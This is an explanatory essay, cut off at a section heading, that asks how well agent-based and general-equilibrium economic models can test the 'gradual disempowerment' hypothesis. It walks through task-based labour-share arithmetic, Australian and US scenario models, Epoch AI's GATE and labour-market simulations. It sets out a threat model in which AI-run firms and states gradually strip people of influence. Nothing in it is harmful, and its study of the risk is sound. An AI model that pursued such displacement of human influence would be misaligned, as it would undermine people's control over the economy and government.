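# What agent-based economic simulations can and cannot tell us about gradual human disempowerment

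## What is gradual disempowerment, and what would a simulation have to show?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could slowly, and perhaps permanently, lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces the human work these systems depend on. It does not require any AI system to seize power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the concept as an alternative to the more familiar scenario of an abrupt takeover, and argued that it could end just as badly. Parts of the argument are older. In 2018, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz asked whether machines that replace labour could price people out of basic necessities. By October 2026, CBS News had covered the idea in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

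Nobody has observed an economy in which humans have been gradually disempowered, so historical data alone cannot settle whether the hypothesis is true. Simulation is one of the few other ways to study it. Agent-based models and computable general equilibrium models can both cover a whole economy, but how useful they are depends on exactly what the hypothesis claims.

### Why institutions serve people at all

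Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures are currently fairly well aligned with people, meaning that they broadly produce what people want, with many exceptions. This is partly because people influence them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. It is also because these systems implicitly depend on people. Firms need staff, treasuries need taxpayers and armies need soldiers who will obey, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably skilled and more or less willing. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this implicit dependence matters more than the explicit acts, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

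The economy depends on people as both customers and workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP). About 60% of GDP goes to the labour share, the part of national income paid for work rather than for owning capital such as buildings, machines or software. The paper describes this proportion as stable for over a century. Most people can buy things only because someone pays them to work. Earlier technologies didn't change this, because they automated narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and workers moved to other tasks. AI may compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, including whatever new work appears. Wages would then no longer be the main way households get money, and without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, households would also matter less as customers.

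Firms would also let AI make decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers, because rivals that do so act faster and spend less. Other pressures also favour replacing people with AI. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while training a human expert takes years. Employers of people must meet minimum wages, safety rules and social contributions that have few equivalents for AI. People also stop training for occupations they expect AI to take over, which makes AI more necessary in those occupations.

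The argument about the state has the same form. Governments have relied on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, and this reliance pushed many of them towards public schooling and wider political rights. A government funded by AI profits needs its citizens less, much as oil-funded "rentier states" do today. If it also automates its police and army, it removes people who could refuse an order, and better surveillance makes protest easier to prevent. Elections might continue throughout. The third system the paper covers is culture. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them used to die out with those communities, but that limit would weaken once AI systems write, spread and select much of what people read and watch.

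Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off through capital, transfers or a basic income, but their share of influence shrinks, and rapid growth may hide the change. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. This could happen, for example, if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that necessities become more expensive while the economy as a whole grows.

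Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the three systems will keep each other in check, because influence between them runs in both directions. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to win favourable laws and public opinion. Fixing a weakness in one system can also move it to another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, households can eat, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. AI also appeals to firms, ministries and lonely individuals for much the same reasons, so the systems are likely to drift away from human interests at the same time.

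The paper gives reasons to expect each of these pressures, but it does not estimate how strong any of them is. Most disagreement with the paper is about their strength.

### Would people let it happen?

A common objection is that people who own capital will still own it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025, accepts that human wages will disappear but finds the economic argument for disempowerment unconvincing. If AI systems earn nothing, all income is capital income and goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, those wages may fall to subsistence because it is easy to make more AI systems. If they earn more than that, governments can tax the income at over half and give the money to people. On this view, the likely result is an extreme concentration of wealth and power among a few humans. The author guesses that this extreme concentration and a catastrophe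 from misaligned AI are each about ten times more likely than a world in which engineers solve the technical problem of aligning AI but all humans lose power anyway.

Kulveit and colleagues argued against relying on capital by pointing to the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution rich but lost power to entrepreneurs. Ownership also depends on enforcement. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, a February 2026 essay, Kulveit observes that a property right is often a row in a database, which a state has to be able and willing to defend. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do practically all the work people do.) 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers, points out in *Extreme power concentration* that such concentration would leave almost everyone without a meaningful say in decisions that shape their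 lives. So the objection changes who ends up with the power more than it changes the ordinary person's position. The distinction still matters a good deal to a modeller, who has to decide whether to track influence between humans and AI systems, among humans, or both.

Voters and governments could also step in. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, assumes that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow process leaves time to understand the problem and to use AI to address it. It also argues that the leaders of the handful of states and companies at the frontier of AI have strong reasons to keep control and are few enough to coordinate.

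The answer in the 2025 paper is that limiting AI means giving up economic value. The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and a country that limits AI alone may find that the most powerful economies are those with the most disempowered populations. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to start taxing AI use early, before they lose any incentive to look after citizens. Both sides are making claims about how fast a political response builds relative to how fast the public's leverage erodes, but neither has measured this.

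Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection, from sociology, in *Why do we need social singularity?* He examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses. He finds that every feedback loop in them reinforces the danger, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. History has many examples of such opposition. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike partly over AI, and many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may organise better than weavers could. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union's social protections, the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy and the lighter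 American rules will each shape AI differently. A public that expects overwhelming AI may also redirect its development before it arrives, just as depositors who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail. He calls that kind of break a "social singularity".

He expects branching paths, some of which still end in the disempowerment that the gradual accounts describe, while others end in backlash, regulation or open conflict. He allows that events could follow the gradual script for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and he concedes that he has no predictive model. The charge that the gradual accounts contain no dampening forces is somewhat too strong, at least against Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation, protest and cultural resistance. But they mostly explain why these forces would weaken, and they do not say how much resistance would be enough. A simulation that copied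 their reasoning would have self-reinforcing loops and nothing to oppose them, so its design would bias it towards collapse.

### Two ways to simulate an economy

The 2025 paper contains no simulation. Its chart of the economic future, in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, is a simplified sketch inspired by simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Its authors want statisticians to record AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. They also ask for early warnings of dangerous feedback, studies of similar dynamics in past technological transitions, and the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Statistics could supply much of this, but locating a tipping point before crossing it takes a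 model. The reasons for simulating economies in general are similar. As *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2025) notes, suitable data are scarce and there are few chances to experiment.

An agent-based model (ABM) is a simulation of many separate households, firms and other actors that follow rules and interact, so that totals such as employment emerge from their behaviour. Suppose the supermarkets in a town install self-checkouts. An ABM represents each cashier separately, with her own savings and rent. Some cashiers lose their jobs and stop going to the café. The café owner, who follows a simple rule about sales and staff, lets a waiter go, and the waiter then spends less too. Other cashiers find work across town. The modeller runs the program month by month, usually many times with different random draws, to see whether the town recovers. The method does not guarantee that it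 will. But someone has to choose every rule, and another plausible set of rules may produce a different result.

A computable general equilibrium (CGE) model is a numerical model of a whole economy, solved for the prices at which all markets clear at once, meaning that buyers want exactly what sellers offer. In such a model, the self-checkouts reduce the labour a shop needs per customer. Wages for shop work fall until other employers hire the former cashiers. Groceries get cheaper, families spend the savings elsewhere, and the industries they buy from expand. The modeller solves for prices and wages that reconcile all these changes, then compares the economy before and after. In the simplest versions, everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one, so unemployment appears only if the modeller builds it in.

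A modeller must also choose a closure, which specifies which quantities adjust to make the model's accounts balance. This choice can decide the result. For example, an economy with no government or foreign trade might have an output of 100 and a labour share of 60%. Workers spend all they earn and owners save half their income, so saving is 20, and investment must equal it. If automation then cuts the labour share to 50%, owners would save 25 at an output of 100. If the modeller lets investment adjust, it rises to 25, output stays at 100, and the extra saving funds more machines. If the modeller holds investment at 20 and lets output adjust, output must fall to 80, where owners save only 20. The choice of closure alone determines whether the same automation leaves output unchanged or cuts it by a fifth.

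Both families can represent more than these small examples suggest. According to *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), they can include varied actors, strategic behaviour and costs that fall on third parties. But the models need to specify how people's decisions change when they deal with AI and how AI agents adapt to people and to each other, and researchers understand little about either. Kulveit is harsher in his essay, where he calls most economic modelling of the world after AGI irrelevant or misleading. He gives the example of a conclusion that depends on ten assumptions all being right. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the conclusion has about a 0.6% chance of holding. This calculation treats the assumptions as independent, which they rarely are, but it explains why he asks modellers to state theirs. He wants them to say whether the AIs are agents, how the model treats their consumption,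 whether they own capital, and what system of government the model assumes.

### Seven dynamics to look for

The hypothesis and the objections to it suggest seven dynamics. A simulation is informative about gradual disempowerment to the extent that it can produce these dynamics, or fail to, without having the result built into its rules.

1. The labour share falls. A model should derive the fall from something, such as the cost of machines. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, derives a share that converges to zero once computing can perform all economically valuable work. Wages need separate attention, because they can rise while the share falls, provided that output grows faster.

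2. Ownership becomes concentrated. To show this a model needs many households with different holdings; a single average household hides it completely. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* expects AI that replaces labour to entrench whoever is already powerful.

3. Demand no longer comes from people. Most models assume that all production finally serves human consumers. To test the hypothesis, a modeller has to allow for AI systems, or firms that they run, as buyers with purposes of their own, and then see whether they crowd people out.

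4. The state no longer needs taxpayers. It is easy to add a tax on AI and a payment to every household. But a model that fixes both in advance has assumed a government that keeps serving its citizens, which is the point in dispute.

5. People delegate decisions to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will first face competition from teams of humans and AI, whose output may already stray from what people value. One small ABM of delegation exists in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026). It tests whether habitual reliance on AI can raise productivity now while eroding the skill that remains when the AI is unavailable. The authors call it a stylized testbed, so it can show that their measures separate the two effects, but not how common the trap is among real people.

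6. The systems feed back on each other. Money has to be able to change policy, and policy to change who earns money. After Jedlička's criticism the loops should also include strikes, regulation and backlash, with strengths that the modeller can vary.

7. The loss becomes irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence, and they have permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. Economists call a change that persists after its cause has gone hysteresis, and a modeller can look for it directly, by making human labour competitive again halfway through a run and watching whether wages, ownership and political influence recover. A CGE model that only compares two equilibria cannot pass or fail this test in any interesting way. If it has a single solution for each set of conditions, restoring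 the old conditions restores the old economy.

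## How do equilibrium models get from automation to the labour share?

Economists usually study a falling labour share, the first of these dynamics, with task-based models. These models divide production into tasks, such as scanning groceries, reviewing a contract or drawing blood, each done by either labour or capital. Capital here includes computing power. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines can take over part of a job without eliminating it.

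Firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever costs less. Suppose a supermarket pays a cashier $20 an hour to serve 40 customers, or 50 cents per customer. A self-checkout that rents for $6 an hour and serves 15 customers costs 40 cents per customer, so it gets the task even though it is slower. A shelf-stacking robot that rents for $60 an hour and works at a person's pace doesn't get its task, because a person costs less. Economists can rank all tasks from those where machines have the greatest advantage to those where people do. At some boundary in that ranking, the two cost the same. Automation moves the boundary into work that people used to do. It moves slightly less far if former cashiers bid down wages or demand for machines bids up their rent, because some tasks near the boundary then stay with people.

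When a machine takes over a task, the money that paid for a worker's time goes to the machine's owner. Economists call this the displacement effect, but the term doesn't always mean that people lose work. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models a fixed workforce in which everyone who gives up one task finds another, so displacement there refers only to tasks that move to capital.

Cheaper production also has a productivity effect, in which firms sell more and so need more labour for the tasks people still do. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) separates this effect from displacement by occupation. Higher productivity raises demand for every occupation in the same proportion, while displacement lowers it only for occupations whose tasks machines take over. The same technology can therefore leave an electrician better off and a cashier worse off.

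New tasks can also restore some of the labour share lost to automation. Self-checkouts, for example, create work for people who repair them and help customers who get stuck. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share settles at about 40% if automation creates no new tasks and at about 60% if new tasks fully balance the automated ones. According to the paper, the fall without new tasks is partly mechanical, since nothing in the model counteracts it. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, then grew at about half the rate of automation until 2017.

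The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share. If output per worker rises by 20% while the labour share falls from 60% to 54%, the wage still rises by 8%. In the main version of the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises wages while shifting income towards capital, but wages fall if AI can replace workers perfectly. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, Tritsaris (2025) simulated a task-based model under many settings and found that policy could influence wages and the labour share largely independently. So a model can easily produce the economic side of relative disempowerment, in which workers earn more but receive a smaller share of income.

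### When machines get cheaper

How far the labour share falls depends on how buyers divide their spending among tasks. The usual formula, which Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, also use, is

s_i = ω_i(c_i/P)^(1−σ), with P^(1−σ) = Σω_j c_j^(1−σ).

Here s_i is the share of all spending that goes to task i, and ω_i is its initial share. The task's unit cost is c_i, which starts at 1 for every task, and P is a price index covering all tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one task replaces another when their relative prices change. Tasks are complements if σ is below one and substitutes if it is above one. The labour share is the sum of s_i over the tasks that people do.

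Suppose labour starts with 60% of spending and machines take over a quarter of its tasks, while wages and the rent of machines stay the same. Before the change, the tasks that people keep had 45% of spending, the tasks that machines already did had 40%, and the newly automated tasks had 15%. If σ is 0.5 and the newly automated tasks become 30% cheaper, their weight falls from 0.15 to 0.15 × 0.7^0.5, or about 0.125. The weights now add up to about 0.975, so the labour share is 0.45 divided by 0.975, or about 46.1%. The rest of the table is calculated the same way.

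| Cost of the automated tasks | Labour share if σ = 0.5 | Labour share if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 30% lower | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| 90% lower | 50.1% | 19.1% |
| 99% lower | 52.0% | 2.8% |

Labour's share falls 15 points as soon as machines take over the tasks, even if they save the firm almost nothing. After that, cheaper machines raise labour's share when σ is 0.5 and nearly eliminate it when σ is 2, because σ determines how much more of a task people buy when it gets cheaper. With σ at 0.5, a task that costs a tenth as much sells only about three times as much, relative to other tasks, so spending on it falls by two thirds. Shoppers, for example, don't make ten times as many trips through the checkout because each trip is cheap, so they spend the savings on other things, including things that people make. With σ at 2, the same price cut multiplies sales by a hundred.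 Spending on the automated task rises tenfold and crowds out spending on human work, as might happen if nearly free AI tutoring replaced most other kinds of teaching.

Even with complements, labour's share in this example would recover to only 52.9%, not 60%, if the automated tasks became free. Further recovery would require new tasks or cheaper versions of the machines that were already in use.

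Fixing the wage and rent keeps the arithmetic simple, but it assumes that the economy can add a lot of capital. In the case where labour's share falls to 19.1%, prices drop so far that the same wage buys more than twice as much as before, compared with about 24% more in the case where labour keeps 50.1%. But if the number of workers stays the same, the economy in the 19.1% case needs more than six times its original capital to keep rents from rising. If it cannot build that much, rents rise and the owners of capital take some of the gain that would have gone to workers. A modeller therefore also has to decide how easily the economy can add capital.

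The evidence on σ is thin, given how much its value matters. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, based on an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates range from below one to above one. The other two models covered in detail in this section also treat tasks as complements, so none of the three covers the right-hand column.

### Australia before and after generative AI

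*Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI* (Lennox and Dixon, 2026) presents a computable general equilibrium (CGE) model of Australia with 45 industries and 97 occupations. In the model, a person can do a task alone or with help from AI, or equipment and AI can do it without a person. Firms choose the cheapest method for each task. The model therefore calculates the amount of automation instead of taking it as an input, although the result still depends on what Lennox and Dixon assume about the technology.

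Those assumptions start from scores that Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, published for each occupation. The agency had language models rate task descriptions to estimate how much of the work AI could assist with and how much it could automate. For the average worker, the scores are 64% for assistance and 38% for automation, and many tasks count towards both. Lennox and Dixon then drew a possible productivity gain for each task from a probability distribution in which a few tasks gain a great deal. Firms in the simulation use AI less than the scores would allow, because AI services cost money and assistance competes with automation. People do 46.7% of labour's original tasks with AI and 44.2% without it, while AI and equipment fully automate the remaining 9.1%.

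Australian GDP ends up 29.8% higher than it would be without generative AI, a change that Lennox and Dixon estimate takes roughly two decades. About a third of the gain comes directly from doing tasks more productively, and the rest from using more capital. Household consumption rises by only 16.2%, because the country has to keep paying for its larger stock of machines and buildings. Investment rises from 34.5% of GDP to 40.7%.

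The labour share falls by 7.6 points, from 60.0% to 52.4% of GDP, although only a small amount of work is fully automated. If the automated tasks made up a proportional part of the wage bill, moving them to machines would lower the labour share by about 5.5 points. Part of the difference probably comes from a change in what Australia produces, since capital-intensive industries such as mining grow faster than most others.

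In Lennox and Dixon's model, most people keep their occupations but do different work in them. Tasks equivalent to about two thirds of current work switch from unaided labour to another method. Employment falls by up to 22% in lower-skilled white-collar occupations and rises by up to 13% in blue-collar ones. Real wages rise in almost every occupation, though they fall slightly for keyboard operators. Inequality in average pay between occupations increases only a little. Lennox and Dixon therefore suspect that the shift of income from workers to owners matters more for distribution than the differences among workers.

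But Lennox and Dixon fix the number of workers in their model and let wages adjust until all of them have jobs, so a clerk whose tasks disappear always finds other work. They also fix the rate of return on capital and the trade balance as a share of GDP, so the saving rate rises enough to pay for the extra investment. This closure, of the kind described earlier, rules out the possibility that falling wages leave firms without enough customers. They also assume that foreign demand for Australian exports rises by 10% as other countries adopt AI, and that AI creates no new tasks.

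The fixed return also makes rising wages much more likely. Korinek and colleagues cite a result by Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning that new technology cannot lower the average wage when any amount of capital is available at an unchanged return. The Australian model does not meet the conditions of that result exactly, because the prices of investment goods can change, but the fixed return probably still explains much of the wage gains. The falling labour share depends less on the fixed return, since income can move towards capital whether or not the return on capital rises.

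Economists at the World Trade Organization (WTO) have built a model with many countries, in which AI both takes over tasks and makes trade cheaper. In *Through the looking glass*, Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues (2025) found that AI could raise world GDP by up to 13.2% over 15 years and trade volumes by 35%. The WTO's *Making trade and AI work together to the benefit of all* (2026) reports results in which the real income of capital rises by 17 to 18%, depending on the scenario, compared with 6 to 7% for low-skilled labour and about 3% for medium- and high-skilled labour. However, the WTO economists started from an outside projection of US productivity growth, and Lennox and Dixon point out that they also set the share of tasks that AI automates in advance. The shift towards capital is therefore closer to an input in the WTO model than in the Australian one.

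### Three scenarios for the United States

Korinek and colleagues examined what different expectations about AI would imply for the United States by 2030. Their model, which the AI company Anthropic published, uses the same task-based reasoning but is not a full CGE model. It has one final product instead of separate industries, and it divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, such as managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, make up 62% of employment, and everyone else is in the second group. In the model, AI can do only cognitive tasks.

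Unlike Lennox and Dixon, Korinek and colleagues allow for unemployment. Wages in cognitive occupations fall too slowly to keep everyone employed, so firms lay people off. These workers then look for jobs, mostly in the other group of occupations, where employers need time to create openings and people from other occupations are at a disadvantage. The model simulates this process month by month. It also allows the return on capital to rise. When the rent on capital goes up by 1%, the economy supplies 3% more capital.

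They chose settings for three scenarios but didn't give any of them a probability. The upper part of the table shows the most important settings, and the lower part shows the results for the start of 2030. GDP and wages are relative to an economy without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labour's tasks done with or by AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
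| Part of that work that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage of cognitive workers | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage of other workers | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the substantial scenario, the labour share already falls by about four percentage points in four years. According to Korinek and colleagues, that is only slightly less than the US decline over the four decades after 1980. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and ran the answers through the model. The median projected labour share for 2030 was 57.2%.

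Their equations show how each effect contributes to the extreme result. In that scenario, AI fully automates 27% of labour's tasks. If this saved no money, it would cut the labour share from 60% to 43.8%. But the automated tasks become much cheaper, and because tasks are complements, some spending shifts back to human work. That alone would lift labour's share to 49.1%. Firms then compete for a limited supply of capital, whose return after depreciation rises from 6.5% to 8.3% a year. Because tasks are complements, the higher cost of capital shifts spending towards capital, and labour's share falls to about 45%.

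In the extreme scenario, workers receive a smaller share of a much larger economy, and their total income is 0.5% higher than it would be without AI. Capital income is 81% higher, so almost all of the extra GDP goes to owners of capital. The average wage rises mainly because fewer people have jobs and because there is a shortage of people to do the work that AI cannot. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31% less. Korinek and colleagues estimate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would make up this loss and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20% better off. No country has made transfers of that size in response to a new technology.

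This is a large change for such a short period, but much of it comes directly from Korinek and colleagues' assumptions. They choose how fast AI improves, how quickly firms adopt it, how much of its work it does alone and how many new tasks appear. Nothing that happens to workers, profits or prices in the model changes those choices. Faster research raises productivity a little but does not automate anything. The size of the labour force also follows a fixed path. The model leaves out politics, financial crises and any fall in consumer demand that layoffs might cause. It also leaves out robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. It may understate the labour share because it leaves out improvements in older kinds of machinery, which would make their output cheaper and shift spending to human tasks.

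Other economists read an early draft, and some of their objections remain unresolved. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, reports that some reviewers doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

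### From computing power to the last human task

Neither model covers a period of full automation. *GATE* (2025) describes a longer-range model that can, built by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. In this model, the pace of automation depends on investment. Society spends part of its output on chips and on research into better hardware and software, which increase its effective computing power. Training larger AI systems extends the range of tasks that AI can do, and running more copies adds "digital workers" to the tasks it can already do. Output grows, and society can invest some of the increase in more computing power.

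Epoch AI wrote total output as

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ.

T combines all labour tasks, whether people or digital workers do them. K is physical capital, F is anything in fixed supply, such as land, and A is the general level of technology. The exponents α and μ set how strongly output responds to K and F. The tasks within T are always complements. Epoch AI chose this restriction to study how the remaining human tasks hold back growth.

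Epoch AI solved *GATE* as the problem of a benevolent planner who chooses investment and assigns workers to maximise the consumption of a representative household, so the model has no hiring firms or wages. This avoided arbitrary choices about how AI markets would work, but calculating a labour share requires an extra assumption about what each input earns. Economists usually assume that each input earns what it adds to output. With *GATE*'s production function, physical capital and land then receive constant shares of income, α and μ, and people and digital workers divide the rest.

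A made-up example shows how people and digital workers would divide the income from labour tasks. Suppose σ is 0.5, AI can do nine tenths of all tasks, and people all work on the last tenth. With ten digital workers for every person, people receive about 11% of the income. With a hundred, they receive 55%, and with ten thousand, more than 99%. This is because digital workers become so plentiful that their work is worth very little, while the tasks that only people can do limit output. If AI then learns those tasks too, each person competes directly with ten thousand digital workers, and people's share drops to about 0.01%.

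This result depends on people moving freely into whatever tasks remain, which is the default setting. Users can instead choose the opposite extreme, in which workers never work again once AI takes over their task, but they can't choose anything in between. Epoch AI also fixed the list of tasks, so AI creates no new ones, and assumed that productivity unrelated to AI stays constant. The number of human workers grows at a preset rate.

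The sudden drop at the end resembles the wage collapse that Kulveit and colleagues sketched, and it fits Restrepo's result for full automation. A stable or rising labour share would therefore not show that people's economic position was safe. They might be earning more only because AI could not yet do the last few tasks. Whether AI ever can in *GATE* depends largely on how much computing power full automation requires, which the user sets.

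## What do agent-based models add on jobs, wages and demand?

Everyone has a job in Lennox and Dixon's model, and the model by Korinek and colleagues leaves out any fall in consumer spending when people lose their jobs. Agent-based models can include both lasting unemployment and its effect on spending, because the method doesn't require wages and prices to adjust until everyone has a job and every product has a buyer.

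### One period in a simulated economy

*Automation and labor market polarization in an evolutionary model with heterogeneous workers* (Bordot and Lorentz, 2021) presents a fairly typical ABM of a whole economy, with 2,000 people and ten firms that make the same consumer good. The model repeats the same steps every period.

Firms first plan their output. They can't know what customers will buy, so they average their last plan and the last demand they faced, then subtract unsold stock. Suppose a firm planned and made 100 units but customers wanted only 90. The average is 95 and 10 units are left over, so the firm plans to make 85, a 15% cut in production after a 10% shortfall in sales.

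The firm then compares its staff with its plan. If it has too many people, it dismisses the least skilled. If it has too few, it advertises jobs at a set wage, which rises with the firm's productivity and, very slightly, if it had trouble recruiting. Unemployed people, and some employed ones, each apply for one job they qualify for, usually favouring better pay. The firm estimates each applicant's skills, with some error, and hires those it ranks highest. Anyone it rejects has to wait for the next period, even if another firm failed to fill an identical job.

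Next, firms set prices by adding a mark-up to their labour costs, and households buy goods. Each person aims to spend 80% of what she spent last period plus 20% of her current income. Someone who used to earn and spend 1,000 and now earns nothing would aim to spend 800, then 640, then 512. Firms therefore lose her business gradually, and some cut their plans several periods after she lost her job. Customers also gradually switch to firms with lower prices and fewer unfilled orders.

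Finally, engineers at each firm try to improve its technology, though they may fail. People get better at the tasks they have practised and worse at the ones they haven't. The next period begins with the updated skills and technologies, and with any unsold goods.

In the ABM in *Distributional Effects of Technological Regime Changes* (Dawid and Hepp, 2021), firms choose among several generations of machines with different prices. A machine reaches its full productivity only if the staff are skilled enough to use it, so a firm with less skilled workers may sensibly buy an older machine. In *Effects of technological change and automation on industry structure and (wage-)inequality* (Dawid and Neugart, 2022), new firms may enter an industry when average profits are positive, and loss-making firms may close when average profits are negative.

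In an agent-based model, unemployment can last because no step in the program sets wages at the level that would end it. Firms can also diverge in technology. Dawid and Hepp simulated a temporary speed-up in technical progress, either by making better machines arrive more often or by making each new machine a bigger improvement while they arrived as often as before. Average productivity growth was the same in both scenarios, but only the bigger improvements split firms into high-tech leaders and laggards in the long run. Firms with fast learners bought better machines, their workers learned more from using them, and this made the next generation of machines worth buying too. Wage inequality rose, then fell as the leaders came to dominate the economy and workers of every skill level benefited from those firms' high productivity.

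A model with one average firm could not produce this split, and a model that only compares equilibria would miss the rise and fall in inequality. The path of progress can also matter, since two kinds of progress with the same average speed led to different economies in the experiment. But the experiment doesn't fully test whether workers could recover from automation, because the new machines remain after progress slows down again. Each machine in this model also needs a fixed amount of labour, so machines never replace people.

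### Who can move to another occupation?

Automation does less harm to people who can easily move to other work. *Automation and occupational mobility* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2019) studies how easily they can, using a network of 464 US occupations built from survey data for 2010 to 2017. The links show how often people moved from one occupation to another. The model covers only the labour market and leaves out wages, prices and consumer spending.

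Each step of the simulation represents 6.75 weeks, in which every unemployed person applies for one job. The probability that someone from occupation i applies for a job in occupation j is

q_ij = v_j A_ij / Σ_l v_l A_il

Here v_j is the number of vacancies in occupation j, and A_ij is the strength of the link from occupation i to occupation j. Each occupation's link to itself is 0.55, and the remaining 0.45 is split among the other occupations in proportion to past moves. Suppose a fifth of cashiers who change occupation become receptionists, so the link from cashier to receptionist is a fifth of 0.45, or 0.09. If there are 10 vacancies for cashiers, 50 for receptionists and none elsewhere, multiplying vacancies by link strength gives 5.5 for cashier and 4.5 for receptionist. An unemployed cashier then has a 55% chance of applying to be a cashier again and a 45% chance of applying to be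 a receptionist.

The program fills each vacancy with a random applicant. Several people may compete for one job while other vacancies attract nobody, so there can be unemployment and unfilled jobs at the same time.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues based their main automation scenario on Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's estimates of the probability that computers could take over each occupation. They treated a probability of 72%, for example, as a loss of 72% of the occupation's working hours, which they acknowledge is a simplification. They then shortened everyone's working week so that the total number of jobs stayed the same.

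Suppose two occupations each have 100 people working 40 hours a week. Automation removes 80% of the hours in one and 20% in the other, which leaves 800 and 3,200 hours a week. If all 200 people share these equally, each works 20 hours. The first occupation now needs only 40 people and the second needs 160, so 60 people have to move. In the simulation, this change follows an S-shaped path over 30 years, and most of it happens within about ten years.

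The table compares the results with those of an imaginary labour market in which people can move into any occupation equally easily. Long-term unemployment means more than 27 weeks without work.

| | Real occupational network | Free movement |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment before automation | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Peak unemployment | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Long-term unemployment before automation | 2.0% | 1.0% |
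| Peak long-term unemployment | 2.6% | Almost unchanged |

The limits on movement more than double the rise in unemployment, even though there are as many jobs as before. Occupations that are close together in the network tend to face similar risks, so the jobs that unemployed people could move to are often disappearing too. Unemployment eventually falls to 5.1%, slightly below where it started. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest it ends up lower because the remaining jobs are concentrated in occupations with many links to each other.

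An occupation's own risk of automation is also a poor predictor of what happens to its workers. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both have a 72% risk, but long-term unemployment rises by 19% among dispatchers and falls by about as much among pharmacy aides, who can move more easily into growing occupations. Childcare workers and electricians have a risk below 10%, yet their long-term unemployment rises because people from other occupations compete for their jobs.

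A second scenario used scores by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues for how suitable each occupation is for machine learning. It had no noticeable effect on total unemployment, because these scores differ much less between occupations and the model responds only to differences. If automation removed half the hours in both of the imaginary occupations above, each would keep its 100 people, now working 20 hours a week. By the same arithmetic, AI could remove 90% of the hours in every occupation without causing any unemployment in the model.

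The model can therefore estimate how hard it is to move people between jobs, but not whether there will be enough paid work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues justify their assumption with historical evidence that working hours have fallen while unemployment has shown no long-run trend. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is partly a prediction that this pattern will end.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also compared the model with the Beveridge curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when there are many vacancies. After a recession, unemployment is usually higher than it was at the same vacancy rate before, so the economy traces a counter-clockwise loop. The model reproduces this loop for the United States after 2007, but they chose several of its settings, including the rates at which people lose jobs and vacancies open, to match this same curve. The match is therefore not evidence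 that the model could have predicted the loop. The model does show that a recession and recovery are enough to produce the loop, without lasting damage to how well employers and workers find each other. This result also depends on the settings, since the loop reversed direction when they gradually swapped the two rates.

### Why it matters whether new firms can enter

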